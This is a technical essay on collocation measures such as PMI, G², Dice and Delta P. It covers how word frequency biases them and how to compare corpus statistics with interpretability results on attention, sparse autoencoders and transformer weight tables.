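Church and Hanks took PMI from Robert Fano's 1961 book on information theory. They wanted a cheaper substitute for word-association experiments, in which psychologists asked a few thousand people to write the first word that came to mind for each of 200 words. As a rough rule, they found that pairs with a PMI above 3 bits tended to be interesting.

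The t-score, z-score and chi-squared are standard significance tests. Karl Pearson introduced chi-squared in 1900, and Berry-Rogghe used z-scores to find collocations in 1973. The biologist Lee Dice used the Dice coefficient in 1945 to measure how often two species live in the same places. Pavel Rychlý turned it into logDice in 2008 because the original values are usually too small for dictionary makers to read easily. Delta P comes from psychology, where it measures how well a cue predicts an outcome. Gries proposed it as a measure of collocation in *50-something years of work on collocations* (2013).

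### How G² works

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, introduced G² to the study of word pairs because the older tests, the z-score and chi-squared, give very inaccurate results for rare words. Those tests assume that counts vary around their expected value in a bell curve, which works when the expected count is above about 5. When it is 0.01, the true chance of seeing the pair at least once is about 1%, but the bell curve makes it roughly 4 × 10²⁰ times smaller. Most word pairs have expected counts far below 1 even in a text of several million words.

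Dunning's test compares two explanations of the same counts. Suppose a corpus has a million word pairs, *a* occurs 1,000 times, *b* occurs 2,000 times, and *b* follows *a* 300 times. If the words are independent, *b* has the same probability after every word, and the best estimate is 2,000 out of a million, or 0.2%. If they are not, the best estimates are 30% after *a* (300 out of 1,000) and 0.17% after all other words (1,700 out of 999,000).

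We then compute how likely the counts are under each explanation. If b has probability p at each of n places, the likelihood of finding it at k of them is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The logarithm of the likelihood is −14,427.2 with a single probability and −13,148.8 with two. G² is twice the difference, about 2,557. If the words were independent, G² would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

Dunning tried G² on 31,777 words of financial text from a Swiss bank. The pairs with the highest G² were "the Swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Chi-squared ranked 18 pairs joint first, and 17 of them occurred only once, including "window frames" and "poultry farms". They tied because chi-squared equals the size of the corpus whenever two words occur only with each other, however rarely they occur. Only 11 of the 2,693 pairs he analysed were common enough for the chi-squared test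 to be valid, and all 11 contained "the".

G² is high both for pairs that occur much more often than expected and for pairs that occur much less often, because both are evidence against independence. Researchers who rank pairs by G² therefore need to put a minus sign in front of the score whenever the observed count O is smaller than the expected count E.

### Four pairs, four rankings

An invented corpus of a million bigrams makes the differences between the measures easier to see. It contains these four pairs:

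| Pair | What it resembles | First word | Second word | Pair count | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the two halves of a rare name | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.000025 |
| B | an ordinary collocation | 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2 |
| C | two function words, like "of the" | 30,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| D | a rare word that needs a common one, like "owing to" | 100 | 60,000 | 90 | 6 |

The measures give them the following scores:

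| Measure | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (bits) | 17.6 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 | A, B, D, C |
| G² | 132 | 2,557 | 13,670 | 443 | C, B, D, A |
| Conditional probability | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 | A, D, B, C |
| Dice | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.003 | A, B, C, D |
| t-score | 2.2 | 17.2 | 69.3 | 8.9 | C, B, D, A |
| z-score | 1,000 | 211 | 146 | 34 | A, B, C, D |
| Chi-squared | 1,000,000 | 44,536 | 23,421 | 1,251 | A, B, C, D |
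| Delta P | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.84 | A, D, B, C |

PMI, G², conditional probability and Dice each rank the pairs in a different order. PMI ranks A first and C last, while G² does the opposite. An interpretability method that reported A as the strongest pair would therefore look very accurate if tested against PMI and very inaccurate if tested against G².

### Strength and evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of measure. PMI, Dice, conditional probability and Delta P estimate effect size, meaning how strong an association is. G², chi-squared, the t-score and the z-score measure how strong the evidence is that any association exists.

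Copying the corpus ten times shows the difference. Every count becomes ten times larger, but the language is the same. B's PMI stays at 7.2 bits and its conditional probability at 0.30, while its G² rises from 2,557 to about 25,568 and its t-score from 17 to 54. A G² from a billion tokens is therefore not comparable with one from a million. G² also has no obvious counterpart inside a model, since the same weights best fit both the original and the enlarged corpus.

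Effect sizes don't show how much text they are based on, so evidence still matters. If two words each occur only once in the corpus, next to each other, their PMI is 19.9 bits, which is higher than A's, but their G² is only about 30. That is still well above the usual threshold for significance, as is the G² of all four pairs in the example. A sensible approach is to use G² or a minimum count to discard pairs with too little data, and then rank the rest by effect size.

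In a later paper, Gries goes further and argues that several popular measures, including G² and the t-score, mostly reflect frequency and only slightly reflect association. He recommends using the log odds ratio to measure association alone and reporting frequency separately. The odds ratio divides the odds of b after a by the odds of b after words other than a. It is about 251 for B, 141 for D and 6 for C, and infinite for A, whose words never occur apart.

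The log odds ratio also fits the algebra of a bigram model, because it measures the same interaction as double centring. In the earlier example of "strong" and "powerful" with "tea" and "computer", the log odds ratio is 6 bits, four times the double-centred score of 1.5.

### Direction

Pair D scores 0.90 on conditional probability but 0.003 on Dice because the association is one-sided. The second word follows the first 90% of the time, but only 90 of the second word's 60,000 occurrences come after the first. PMI, G², Dice, chi-squared and the t- and z-scores are symmetric, so swapping the two words' frequencies does not change the result. Conditional probability and Delta P are directional, and each has a different value when computed from the second word to the first.

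A symmetric measure can still use ordered counts. Church and Hanks, for example, count "doctors" before "nurses" separately from "nurses" before "doctors". But for either count, their formula cannot show which word better predicts the other.

Gries found that a single score for a word pair can hide large differences between the two directions. He computed Delta P in both directions for 262 two-word units from the spoken part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. For 68 of them, the two values differed by at least 0.5. "Ipso facto" and "de facto" both have a high PMI, but the association is stronger in opposite directions. "Ipso" is practically always followed by "facto", so the forward Delta P is 1, while the backward value is 0.25. "De" begins many other phrases, so the forward value for "de facto" is only 0.01, while the backward value is 0.75.

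In a model that processes text from left to right, only the forward direction affects the next token. If an interpretability method indicates that "de" does little to promote "facto", that result agrees with the forward Delta P, but a comparison with PMI would wrongly count it as an error.

Delta P and conditional probability are nearly equal when b is rare outside the pair, but they differ more when b is common. For D, conditional probability is 0.90 and Delta P is 0.84, because 6% of other words are followed by b. Delta P subtracts this baseline, whereas PMI divides by a similar one, which matters for weaker collocations. In the earlier example where "tea" is a hundred times as common after "strong" as it is overall, the PMI is 6.6 bits but the Delta P is about 0.01. Delta P is high only when a word strongly determines its neighbour, which excludes most of what people would call collocations.

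### Comparing the measures with human labels

Since the 1990s, linguists have tried to choose an association measure by experiment. They extract candidate pairs from a corpus, ask people to mark the true collocations, and check which measure ranks those highest.

Pecina and Schlesinger ran one of the largest of these comparisons, with 82 measures. They took the Czech pairs that occurred more than five times and removed combinations of word classes that never form collocations, such as a conjunction with a preposition. This left 12,232 candidates. Three trained linguists independently marked idioms, technical terms, names, stock phrases and verb phrases such as "make a decision". Their agreement on whether a pair was a collocation at all was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) between 0.52 and 0.58. Pecina and Schlesinger accepted only the 2,557 pairs that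 all three had marked.

Each of the 82 measures was scored by its average precision, which is the share of true collocations among the top-ranked pairs, averaged over different depths in the ranking. A random order scores 20.9%. The best measure, which compares the contexts of the pair with those of its separate words, scored 66.5%. Sixteen others were almost as good, including PMI, chi-squared and the z-score. Dice came 23rd, G² 48th, the t-score 70th, conditional probability 71st and the plain frequency of the pair 80th.

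An earlier German study found nearly the reverse order. Evert and Krenn (2001), in *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*, took 4,652 adjective-noun pairs from legal texts and had two people mark the typical combinations. They counted a pair as a true collocation if either person had marked it, and 15.8% of the pairs qualified. G² did best. True collocations made up 65% of the shorter of its two top-ranked lists, compared with 57% for the t-score, 51% for plain frequency, 36% for chi-squared and 23% for PMI.

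They repeated the comparison with 14,654 newspaper examples of a prepositional phrase combined with a verb, such as the German for "make available". This time the t-score was best, and plain frequency did about as well as G² or better. The best measure depended on the kind of phrase, even within one study.

Rare pairs do not seem to explain PMI's poor result on the German lists, although those lists included pairs that occurred only two or three times and the Czech list did not. Evert and Krenn expected rare pairs to be the cause, but when they kept only the more frequent pairs, PMI was still weak compared with the other measures. Two other differences between the studies may have contributed. Legal texts repeat their set phrases, which favours measures that rank frequent pairs highly. Pecina and Schlesinger also averaged over most of the ranking, including depths at which the German study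 found hardly any difference between measures, but neither this nor the legal texts can account for the size of the reversal.

More recent studies have not found a single best measure either. *Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) compared sixteen measures, using online dictionaries in place of human judges. It found that PMI, Dice and the z-score were better at finding rare collocations, and that the t-score and G² were better for frequent ones. Evert, Uhrig and colleagues (2017), in *E-VIEW-Alation*, tested measures against two English collocation dictionaries. Köhler and colleagues report that the best choice depended strongly on which dictionary was used as the standard. Evert and Krenn (2005) had already warned that such results do not transfer easily to a new setting, and advised researchers to test measures under conditions as close as possible to the intended use.

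The length of the phrase matters as well. *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) evaluated measures against an exact significance test instead of human labels. A simplified form of G² did extremely well. MI3, a variant of PMI that cubes the observed count to favour frequent pairs, did almost as well on three-word sequences. However, this comparison shows which formulas approximate the exact test, and a measure of effect size need not do so.

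The measures contain different information. When Pecina and Schlesinger trained a small neural network to combine all 82 scores, average precision rose to 80.8%. The combined score is useful for making dictionaries, but it would be a poor corpus score for checking a language model, because the network learned from human labels what a collocation is and its output is no longer a statistic of the text alone.

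### Comparing the measures with reading times

Reading times may show which associations affect people as they read, whereas labels record what people decide after thinking about a phrase. McConnell and Blumenthal-Dramé (2019), in *Effects of task and corpus-derived association scores on the online processing of collocations*, used reading times to test six association measures (PMI, MI3, Dice, the t-score, the z-score and G²).

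In one experiment, 123 native speakers of English read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to see each new word. Ninety-one of the sentences contained a modifier-noun pair, such as "vast majority", and 157 were filler. The pairs' association scores came from the British National Corpus. If a measure captures the associations readers use, they should read the noun faster when the pair has a higher score.

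PMI and G² can rank ordinary phrases in opposite orders, as two of the stimuli show. "Refreshing beverage" occurs twice in the corpus and "strong argument" 76 times. PMI is higher for "refreshing beverage" (11.3 bits against 5.5), while G² is higher for "strong argument" (436 against 27).

None of the six measures predicted reading times in the expected direction at the study's significance level of 0.005, which was strict to account for the number of tests. Two simpler numbers did, namely the frequency of the pair and the backward conditional probability, which is the share of the noun's occurrences that come after that modifier. Both effects were stronger on the noun itself when the comprehension questions between sentences were multiple-choice than when readers typed their answers. The six measures may still be relevant to reading, since the threshold was strict, but they clearly did worse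 than the two simpler numbers, which need no comparison with chance.

Different measures did best on other reading data. In a 2008 study described by Gries, Daniel Wiechmann compared 47 association measures with reading times. Minimum sensitivity, the smaller of the forward and backward conditional probabilities, did best, but an exact significance test was not significantly worse.

Human data may be a poor guide for choosing a language model's association measure, because the measure that best fits human readers may not describe what the model has learned. Backward probability fits readers well, but they cannot use it to predict the noun, because computing it requires knowing the noun. McConnell and Blumenthal-Dramé think it reflects how readers connect the noun to the word before it. A language model is instead trained to estimate forward probability.

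No measure performs best on all these tasks, and there is little reason to expect one to, because the tasks involve different questions. Someone testing a claim about a language model has an advantage over the linguists, since the claim usually determines the question. If the claim is that a component makes "tea" more likely after "strong", it concerns a forward effect on the next token, so the right comparison is conditional probability or Delta P. If the claim is that a component represents the attraction between the words, apart from how common each one is, the right comparison is PMI or the log odds ratio, with a minimum count. The researcher should settle on the text, counting rules and measure before looking at the method's scores.

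## Keeping word frequency from producing the agreement

Word frequency can make a corpus score and a method score agree because common words have larger counts, change a model's weights more often during training, and give an interpretability method more occurrences to analyse. How strong this effect is depends partly on the association measure, since some measures favour rare words and others favour common pairs.

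### Where the biases come from

PMI is biased towards rare words because it divides by an expected count, which can be extremely small for them. If two words each occur once in a million bigrams, and they occur together, their PMI is 19.9 bits on the basis of a single co-occurrence. If the second word had been anywhere else in the text, their PMI would have been minus infinity.

Chance alone gives many word pairs a high PMI. Suppose a corpus of a million bigrams contains 1,000 words that occur ten times each, independently of each other. They can form a million ordered pairs, each with an expected count of 0.0001, so about 100 of these pairs will occur by chance. Each of those has a PMI of at least 13.3 bits, so sorting by PMI would rank about 100 chance pairs above B, the ordinary collocation in the earlier four-pair example, which has only 7.2 bits.

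The maximum possible PMI also falls as words become more common. No pair can occur more often than its rarer word, so PMI cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the corpus size to the more common word's count. In a corpus of about a million words, the maximum is 19.9 bits for two words that occur once each, but only 6.6 bits if one word makes up 1% of the text.

G² and the t-score favour common pairs because they grow with the counts. Duplicating a corpus to ten times its size leaves PMI unchanged but multiplies G² by 10 and the t-score by √10. A common pair with slight attraction can therefore outscore a rarer pair with strong attraction.

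### How closely the measures follow frequency

Gries (2022), in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, tested this on the nouns that follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the British National Corpus. For each adjective, a curve predicting a pair's G² from the logarithm of its count explained 93% to 98% of the variation in G². The log odds ratio, which measures association alone, explained only 3% to 6% of it. The t-score followed the pair count just as closely as G² did, while PMI was almost interchangeable with the log odds ratio and hardly depended on the pair count.

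"Sealynx" has the highest log odds ratio of all the nouns that follow "fast", yet "fast sealynx" and "fast roads" have nearly the same G² (43.8 and 42.4). Gries found a starker case when he used G² to find words typical of one candidate in speeches from the 2016 American election. "Hillaryclinton", from a web address, occurs 26 times in Clinton's speeches and never in Trump's. "About" occurs 579 times in Clinton's and 1,386 times in Trump's, which are almost four times as long. Their G² values are 81.6 and 81.7, although their odds ratios are about 200 and 1.6.

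Gries warns that a measure influenced by word frequency, such as G², can match outside evidence well for the wrong reason. If an interpretability method's scores also rise with frequency, G² will probably match them better than PMI does. A researcher who then chooses the best-fitting measure will have chosen the one most influenced by frequency.

PMI can be only weakly related to the pair count and still be biased towards rare words, because that bias concerns the frequencies of the separate words. For a fixed adjective and pair count, PMI rises by one bit each time the noun becomes half as common. *How can we communicate (visually) what we (usually) mean by collocation* (2023), a reply to Gries, similarly points out that another frequency parameter strongly influences the odds ratio. A researcher who shows that a score is unrelated to the pair count should therefore also check it against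 the count of each word.

### The usual corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction is to set a minimum count for each word. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (*Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, 2015) ignored all words that occurred fewer than 100 times in 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Setting a minimum count for each pair instead can create a new bias. If the minimum is six, two words that occur ten times each in a million bigrams pass only if their PMI is at least 15.9 bits, whereas two words that occur 10,000 times each can pass with a PMI of −4 bits. Among the remaining pairs, rare words will appear to attract each other more. Requiring an expected count of at least five would avoid this, but it would exclude even collocation B, which has an expected count of 2.

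Positive PMI replaces all negative values with zero, including the minus infinity of unseen pairs. This makes the table easier to work with but, as Levy and colleagues point out, doesn't remove the bias towards rare words. It also discards all information about which words occur together less often than chance would predict, so it can't be used to test a claim that a component makes some next word less likely.

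Normalised PMI divides PMI by the negative logarithm of the pair's probability, which puts every score between −1 and 1. The scaling doesn't help with rare pairs either. Two words that each occur once, side by side, get the maximum score of 1, while collocation B gets 0.62.

Some forms of normalisation reintroduce the effect of word frequency. The difference between the PMI of "strong tea" and that of "powerful tea" doesn't depend on how common "tea" is, because the frequency of "tea" cancels out. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) uses derivatives to show that the difference does depend on the shared word's frequency if one normalises by that frequency. A difference of 3 bits becomes 0.45 if the shared word makes up 1% of the text and 0.23 if it makes up 0.01%.

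Levy and colleagues had more success with word2vec's smoothing, which raises the count of each context word (the second word of the pair) to the power 0.75 before computing its probability. This lowers the PMI of rare context words. A context word 10,000 times rarer than another loses 3.3 bits relative to it. On eight tests of word similarity and analogies, smoothing improved positive PMI's scores by about 3 points on average, and by 9.2 points on one test.

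These tests measured how useful the word vectors were, not whether the scores were free of word frequency's influence. Smoothing as in word2vec leaves a quarter of the logarithm of the second word's frequency in the score, so a method score that also contains some of this frequency will match the smoothed version better. Double centring removes this term, so smoothing has no benefit if the scores are double-centred before they are compared.

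Gries proposes a correction that works with any measure. He keeps the frequencies of the two words fixed, finds the lowest and highest scores the pair could get, and reports where the actual score lies between them. Platt, who reviewed Gries's 2024 book on corpus measures, notes that this reduced the share of variation that frequency explains from 99% to 5% for G², but only from 71% to 36% for the t-score.

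Platt also objects that the correction can reverse rankings that were right. In the British National Corpus, "quick advance" occurs once, against an expected count of about 0.1, and "quick time" occurs 19 times, against about 4.1. Their PMI values are 3.4 and 2.2 bits, but after rescaling "quick advance" gets 0.23 and "quick time" 0.51. The expected count cancels out in the rescaling because it is part of the actual PMI and of the lowest and highest possible PMI. Both nouns are more common than "quick", so the rescaled score depends only on the pair count and the frequency of "quick", which makes it a measure of frequency. Still, one occurrence of "quick advance" is very little evidence for ranking it first.

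A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is without changing the score. The odds ratio has a simple interval, which *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) uses to test whether a PMI-based measure of bias differs from zero. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of 1/count over the four cells of the contingency table. For "new companies", which occurs 8 times in Manning and Schütze's newspaper corpus, the odds ratio is 1.55 and the 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 3.10. The interval includes 1, which means no association, so the data are compatible with no attraction between the words.

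This formula treats every bigram as an independent event, but a word that has occurred once in a text is likely to occur there again. In *Toward more careful corpus statistics*, Gries (2022) shows the effect of this with "give" and "given", which occur 444 and 365 times in a million words of British English. When he drew 1,000 samples of random words from the corpus, the intervals for the two counts were 405 to 484 and 327 to 401, so "give" seemed clearly more common. The intervals overlapped heavily when he sampled whole texts instead.

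Drawing whole texts is the better method for association scores too, but the resulting intervals can be very wide. According to Platt, Gries found that a million-word corpus provides little information about the associations of words that occur fewer than 16 times, and most words are that rare. A language model's training text is far larger, but it also contains far more rare words.

### A test case: attention in three small models

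Correcting the corpus score for word frequency is not enough if the method's score also depends on frequency. In *Decoding Self-Attention*, Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026) compared the attention between words with the number of times they occur together. They trained a small GPT-style model on each of three corpora: 77 speeches by Emmanuel Macron (about 503,000 words of French), works by Cicero (555,000 words of Latin) and 37 plays by Shakespeare (1.2 million words of English). Each model had one transformer block with two attention heads and nearly six million weights, and processed 20 words at a time.

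Vanni and colleagues then ran each model on its own training text. For each pair of words, they added up the attention between them over all the 20-word passages in which both occurred. They ignored order, so attention from "Romani" to "populi" and from "populi" to "Romani" went into the same total. Finally, they correlated these totals with raw co-occurrence counts for the 300 most frequent words in each corpus, leaving out about five outliers. They repeated this with counts from windows of different sizes:

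| Words on each side | French | Latin | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

From these correlations, Vanni and colleagues conclude that most of the information in attention scores corresponds to the frequency of the pairs. But a sum over occurrences always contains the number of occurrences:

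summed attention = number of co-occurrences × mean attention per co-occurrence

Among the most frequent words of a corpus, the counts vary enormously from pair to pair. Unless mean attention varies just as much in the opposite direction, the totals will follow the counts. In this invented example, the model pays more attention to the rarer pairs:

| Pair | Co-occurrences | Mean attention | Summed attention |
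|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 250 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 120 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.04 | 32 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.12 | 12 |

Summed attention correlates with the counts at 0.99, and mean attention correlates with them at −0.59. The first correlation is almost no evidence of what the model has learned.

A model that has learned nothing about words could also get a high correlation. Suppose it spreads its attention evenly, so that the word at position 10 gives one tenth of its attention to itself and one tenth to each of the nine words before it. Mean attention then depends only on the positions of the words, and the totals closely follow the counts. An untrained transformer usually does nearly the same, because its small random weights barely distinguish one word from another. Vanni and colleagues report no results for an untrained model, so their table doesn't show how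 much of the correlation comes from training.

They also interpret the higher correlations in narrow windows as a sign that short-distance relationships dominate the prediction of the next word. Attention spread evenly across words can produce some of this pattern, because a word at position n then gives a weight of 1/n to itself and to each word before it. If the 20-word passages start one word apart, an adjacent pair falls into 19 of them, with its second word at positions 2 to 20. Its total attention weight is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 2.6. Two words that are ten apart fall into only ten passages, and their total is about 0.67. Adjacent pairs therefore get almost four times the weight before the model has learned anything.

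Using Pearson's coefficient on raw counts worsens the problem, because it depends mostly on the few largest values, which belong to pairs of function words. Vanni and colleagues also set the lower half of both tables to zero, since it repeats the upper half. If those zeros were included in the calculation, they raised the correlation further.

Word frequency has less influence on another part of the study. Vanni and colleagues applied correspondence analysis, which compares the proportions within rows and columns instead of their sizes, to the summed attention. Words of the same grammatical class grouped together, as did the words in fixed expressions such as "populus Romanus" in the Latin corpus. The frequencies of single words can't produce these groupings alone, but the pair counts could, and Vanni and colleagues note that ordinary frequency tables give similar results.

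### Could a frequency table replace attention?

Vanni and colleagues suggest that developers could save computing by using frequency data to initialise attention or replace it entirely. The correlations only weakly support replacement. A model has to divide its attention within a single passage, and summing over the corpus removes the information about how to do that. If raw counts set the attention directly, most of it would go to words like "the" in almost every passage.

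A fixed table also gives a pair the same score in every text, while attention can depend on what came earlier. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies transformers in which a first layer copies information about preceding tokens and a second layer attends to earlier places that fully or partly match the current context. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, such a model can attend to the earlier "Dalloway", however rare the name is in the training text. This objection is weaker for the models of Vanni and colleagues, which have only one block, and a fixed table might miss little of what they do.

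Using corpus statistics as a starting point for training is more plausible, since Im and colleagues predicted early attention weights from the text. But their statistic is quite different from a raw co-occurrence count.

A researcher could settle the question for small models by training one with ordinary attention, one with attention fixed by the frequency table and one with even attention, then comparing how well they predict new text. If the model using the table predicts no better than the one with even attention, the table's frequencies contribute nothing. Vanni and colleagues did not run this comparison.

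### A procedure for removing frequency from the comparison

The researcher should first average the method's score over each pair's occurrences instead of summing it. Attention scores also need a correction for position, because evenly spread attention gives each word one half at position 2 and one twentieth at position 20. Dividing each attention value by the even share at its position corrects for this, so a result of 3 means three times the attention an even spread would give. Averages over a handful of occurrences are unreliable, so each pair needs a minimum number of occurrences.

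The next step is to run the same method on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially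 for the larger models.

The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network normally gives the same token the same vector each time, so features can track individual words even if the network has never been trained. Most features from the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, and they did not become more complex in later layers as those from trained models did. A method that finds word-level patterns in a trained model may therefore find many of them in a random one.

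The randomisation method also matters. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia with its original weights from before training, and with random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The second version's results were closer to those of the trained model, which makes it a stricter baseline. In a third version, they randomised everything except the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. This version is unsuitable as a baseline for word pairs because the product of those two matrices can itself contain bigram statistics.

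An untrained baseline does not rule out the possibility that the model learned only how common each word is in training. To address this, the researcher looks for a frequency-matched control for each collocation. The control is a pair whose words are about as common as the collocation's, but whose observed count is close to its expected count. The researcher then checks whether the method scores the collocation higher than its control.

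Recombining the tested words also produces controls. For example, "strong tea" and "powerful computer" become "strong computer" and "powerful tea". Adding the scores of the original pairs and subtracting those of the recombined pairs removes single-word effects, as the log odds ratio does for counts. However, this exaggerates the contrast if the recombined words occur together less often than chance predicts, as "powerful" and "tea" do.

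Controls matched to collocations on word frequency still differ from them in pair frequency. A collocation with a PMI of 7 bits occurs 128 times as often as a control with the same word frequencies, so it would score higher in any comparison of sums. It therefore helps to add some comparisons between equally frequent pairs, which a method that only tracks pair counts cannot tell apart. For example, "Ayatollah Ruhollah" and "time last" both occur 20 times in the newspaper corpus.

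Regression can check many pairs at once. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examined whether a cue from the environment made the matching word less surprising to a model. At many points in training, it measured how well the logarithm of the co-occurrence count predicted the size of this effect. At first the effect followed the counts, but later improvements did not. Raw co-occurrence therefore doesn't explain everything the model learned, though a different corpus statistic, such as PMI, might explain more.

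To compare a corpus score with a method score, the researcher should report a partial correlation as well as the ordinary one. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and u and v are their correlations with log word frequency, the partial correlation is

(r − uv) / √((1 − u²)(1 − v²))

If the two scores correlate at 0.80 and each correlates with frequency at 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.28, so most of the apparent agreement came from frequency. In practice, each word in the pair has its own frequency, and a regression can control for both. The partial correlation formula removes only straight-line relationships, and Gries's curves show that frequency effects can be curved, so it is safer to repeat the comparison within narrow frequency bands.

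When the corpus score is PMI, the researcher can control for the two word counts but not for the pair count as well. PMI is the log pair count minus the two log word counts, plus a constant, so holding all three counts fixed leaves no variation in PMI for the method to match.

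## Checking claims about weights and circuits

Running an interpretability method on a corpus can put the corpus's pair counts into the method's score, as the summed attention of Vanni and colleagues showed. A researcher can avoid this by multiplying the right weight matrices to get a table with an association score for every pair of tokens. This needs no text, so a match with corpus counts can only come from training. But in a model with layers, each table holds only part of what the model learned, which makes the match hard to judge.

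### The direct path in deeper models

In a zero-layer model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding has to hold all the bigram statistics. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this path in deeper models as holding the bigram statistics that the other parts don't supply. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no general rule of grammar predicts.

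Suppose that "Obama" after "Barack" and "be" after "to" both need a logit 6 above average. The layers might add 5 for "be", because verbs often follow "to", but only 1 for "Obama". In training, the direct path then learns to add the rest, which is 1 for "be" and 5 for "Obama", even though both words need the same total. A poor match between the direct path and corpus bigrams is therefore normal in a deep model. It doesn't refute the researcher's reading of the weights or the claim that the model learned the bigrams.

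Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured this match by setting all attention and feedforward weights to zero, leaving only the direct path. They compared each token's surprisal under the resulting model with its surprisal under a bigram model. The correlation was 0.31 for Pythia 160M, 0.63 for Pythia 1B and 0.68 for a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. These values may overstate how much information about word pairs the direct path contains. Common tokens usually have low surprisal under any bigram model, so a model that encoded only single-token frequencies would also show some correlation.

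Some models, such as GPT-2, cannot store the order of a token pair on the direct path because they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (weight tying). Apart from the effects of normalisation, the direct-path score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors, which is also the score for "Barack" after "Obama". Any difference between the two orders has to come from the layers. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that the shared matrix mostly serves the output side, where it is used to distinguish possible next tokens.

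### Large weights for pairs that never occur

Even in a small model, the largest entry on the direct path can be for a token pair that never occurs in the training text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer on about 98 million tokens of English and code. They studied how it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the final "E" follows the token "IN". The largest direct-path entry for "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

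The cause is probably the narrow embedding. With 4,096 tokens, the direct path has about 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training that raises a useful entry also changes others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted results interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general rather than one example at a time.

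Turner and colleagues also sort the entries by effectiveness and by helpfulness. An entry's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over a text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The entry for "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective entries for "IN", because other parts of the model make that token very unlikely. The list for "IN" starts with "T" and "E" when sorted by effectiveness. An entry's size was only weakly related to its helpfulness.

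Sorting by helpfulness makes the table more readable but spoils it for a comparison with the corpus. Take a direct-path entry of size w from token a to token b, and let p be the probability that the model gives b at some occurrence of a. Removing the entry changes the loss there by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)) + w × (1 if b comes next, 0 if not)

Averaged over all occurrences of a, the last term is w times the conditional probability of b after a, so helpfulness contains the corpus statistic. If b never follows a, that term is zero and the other term is negative for any positive w, so the entry always counts as harmful. If a researcher keeps only the helpful positive entries, all of them will belong to pairs that occur in the text, whatever the model learned. Effectiveness doesn't have this problem because it uses the model's own probabilities instead of the tokens that came next. But it is an average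 over text, so it favours entries for common first tokens.

### Skip-trigram tables

Elhage and colleagues studied models with one attention layer and no feedforward layers. In these models, the logits are the sum of the direct path and one term for each attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer). Two tables describe each head. The query-key (QK) table gives a score for how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token. The output-value (OV) table lists how much an earlier token, once attended to, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

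Together the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows B. For example, "Israel" earlier in the text makes "nes" more likely after "K", because the tokenizer splits "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, into pieces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues mostly searched for the largest.

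The direct path can already account for how often C follows B, so a suitable corpus score for a skip-trigram is the extra effect of A:

log P(C | B, with A earlier) − log P(C | B)

If "mind" follows "in" 0.2% of the time overall but 4% of the time when "keep" occurs a few words earlier, the score is ln(4/0.2), or about 3.0. An ordinary collocation count for "keep" and "mind" leaves out the word in between, so it is a less exact match.

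Lists of collocations also miss most of what these heads do. In one of the models, about 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning attending to a token raised the probability of that token. Words tend to recur in real text, but a corpus score covers this only if the researcher counts pairs of a word with itself.

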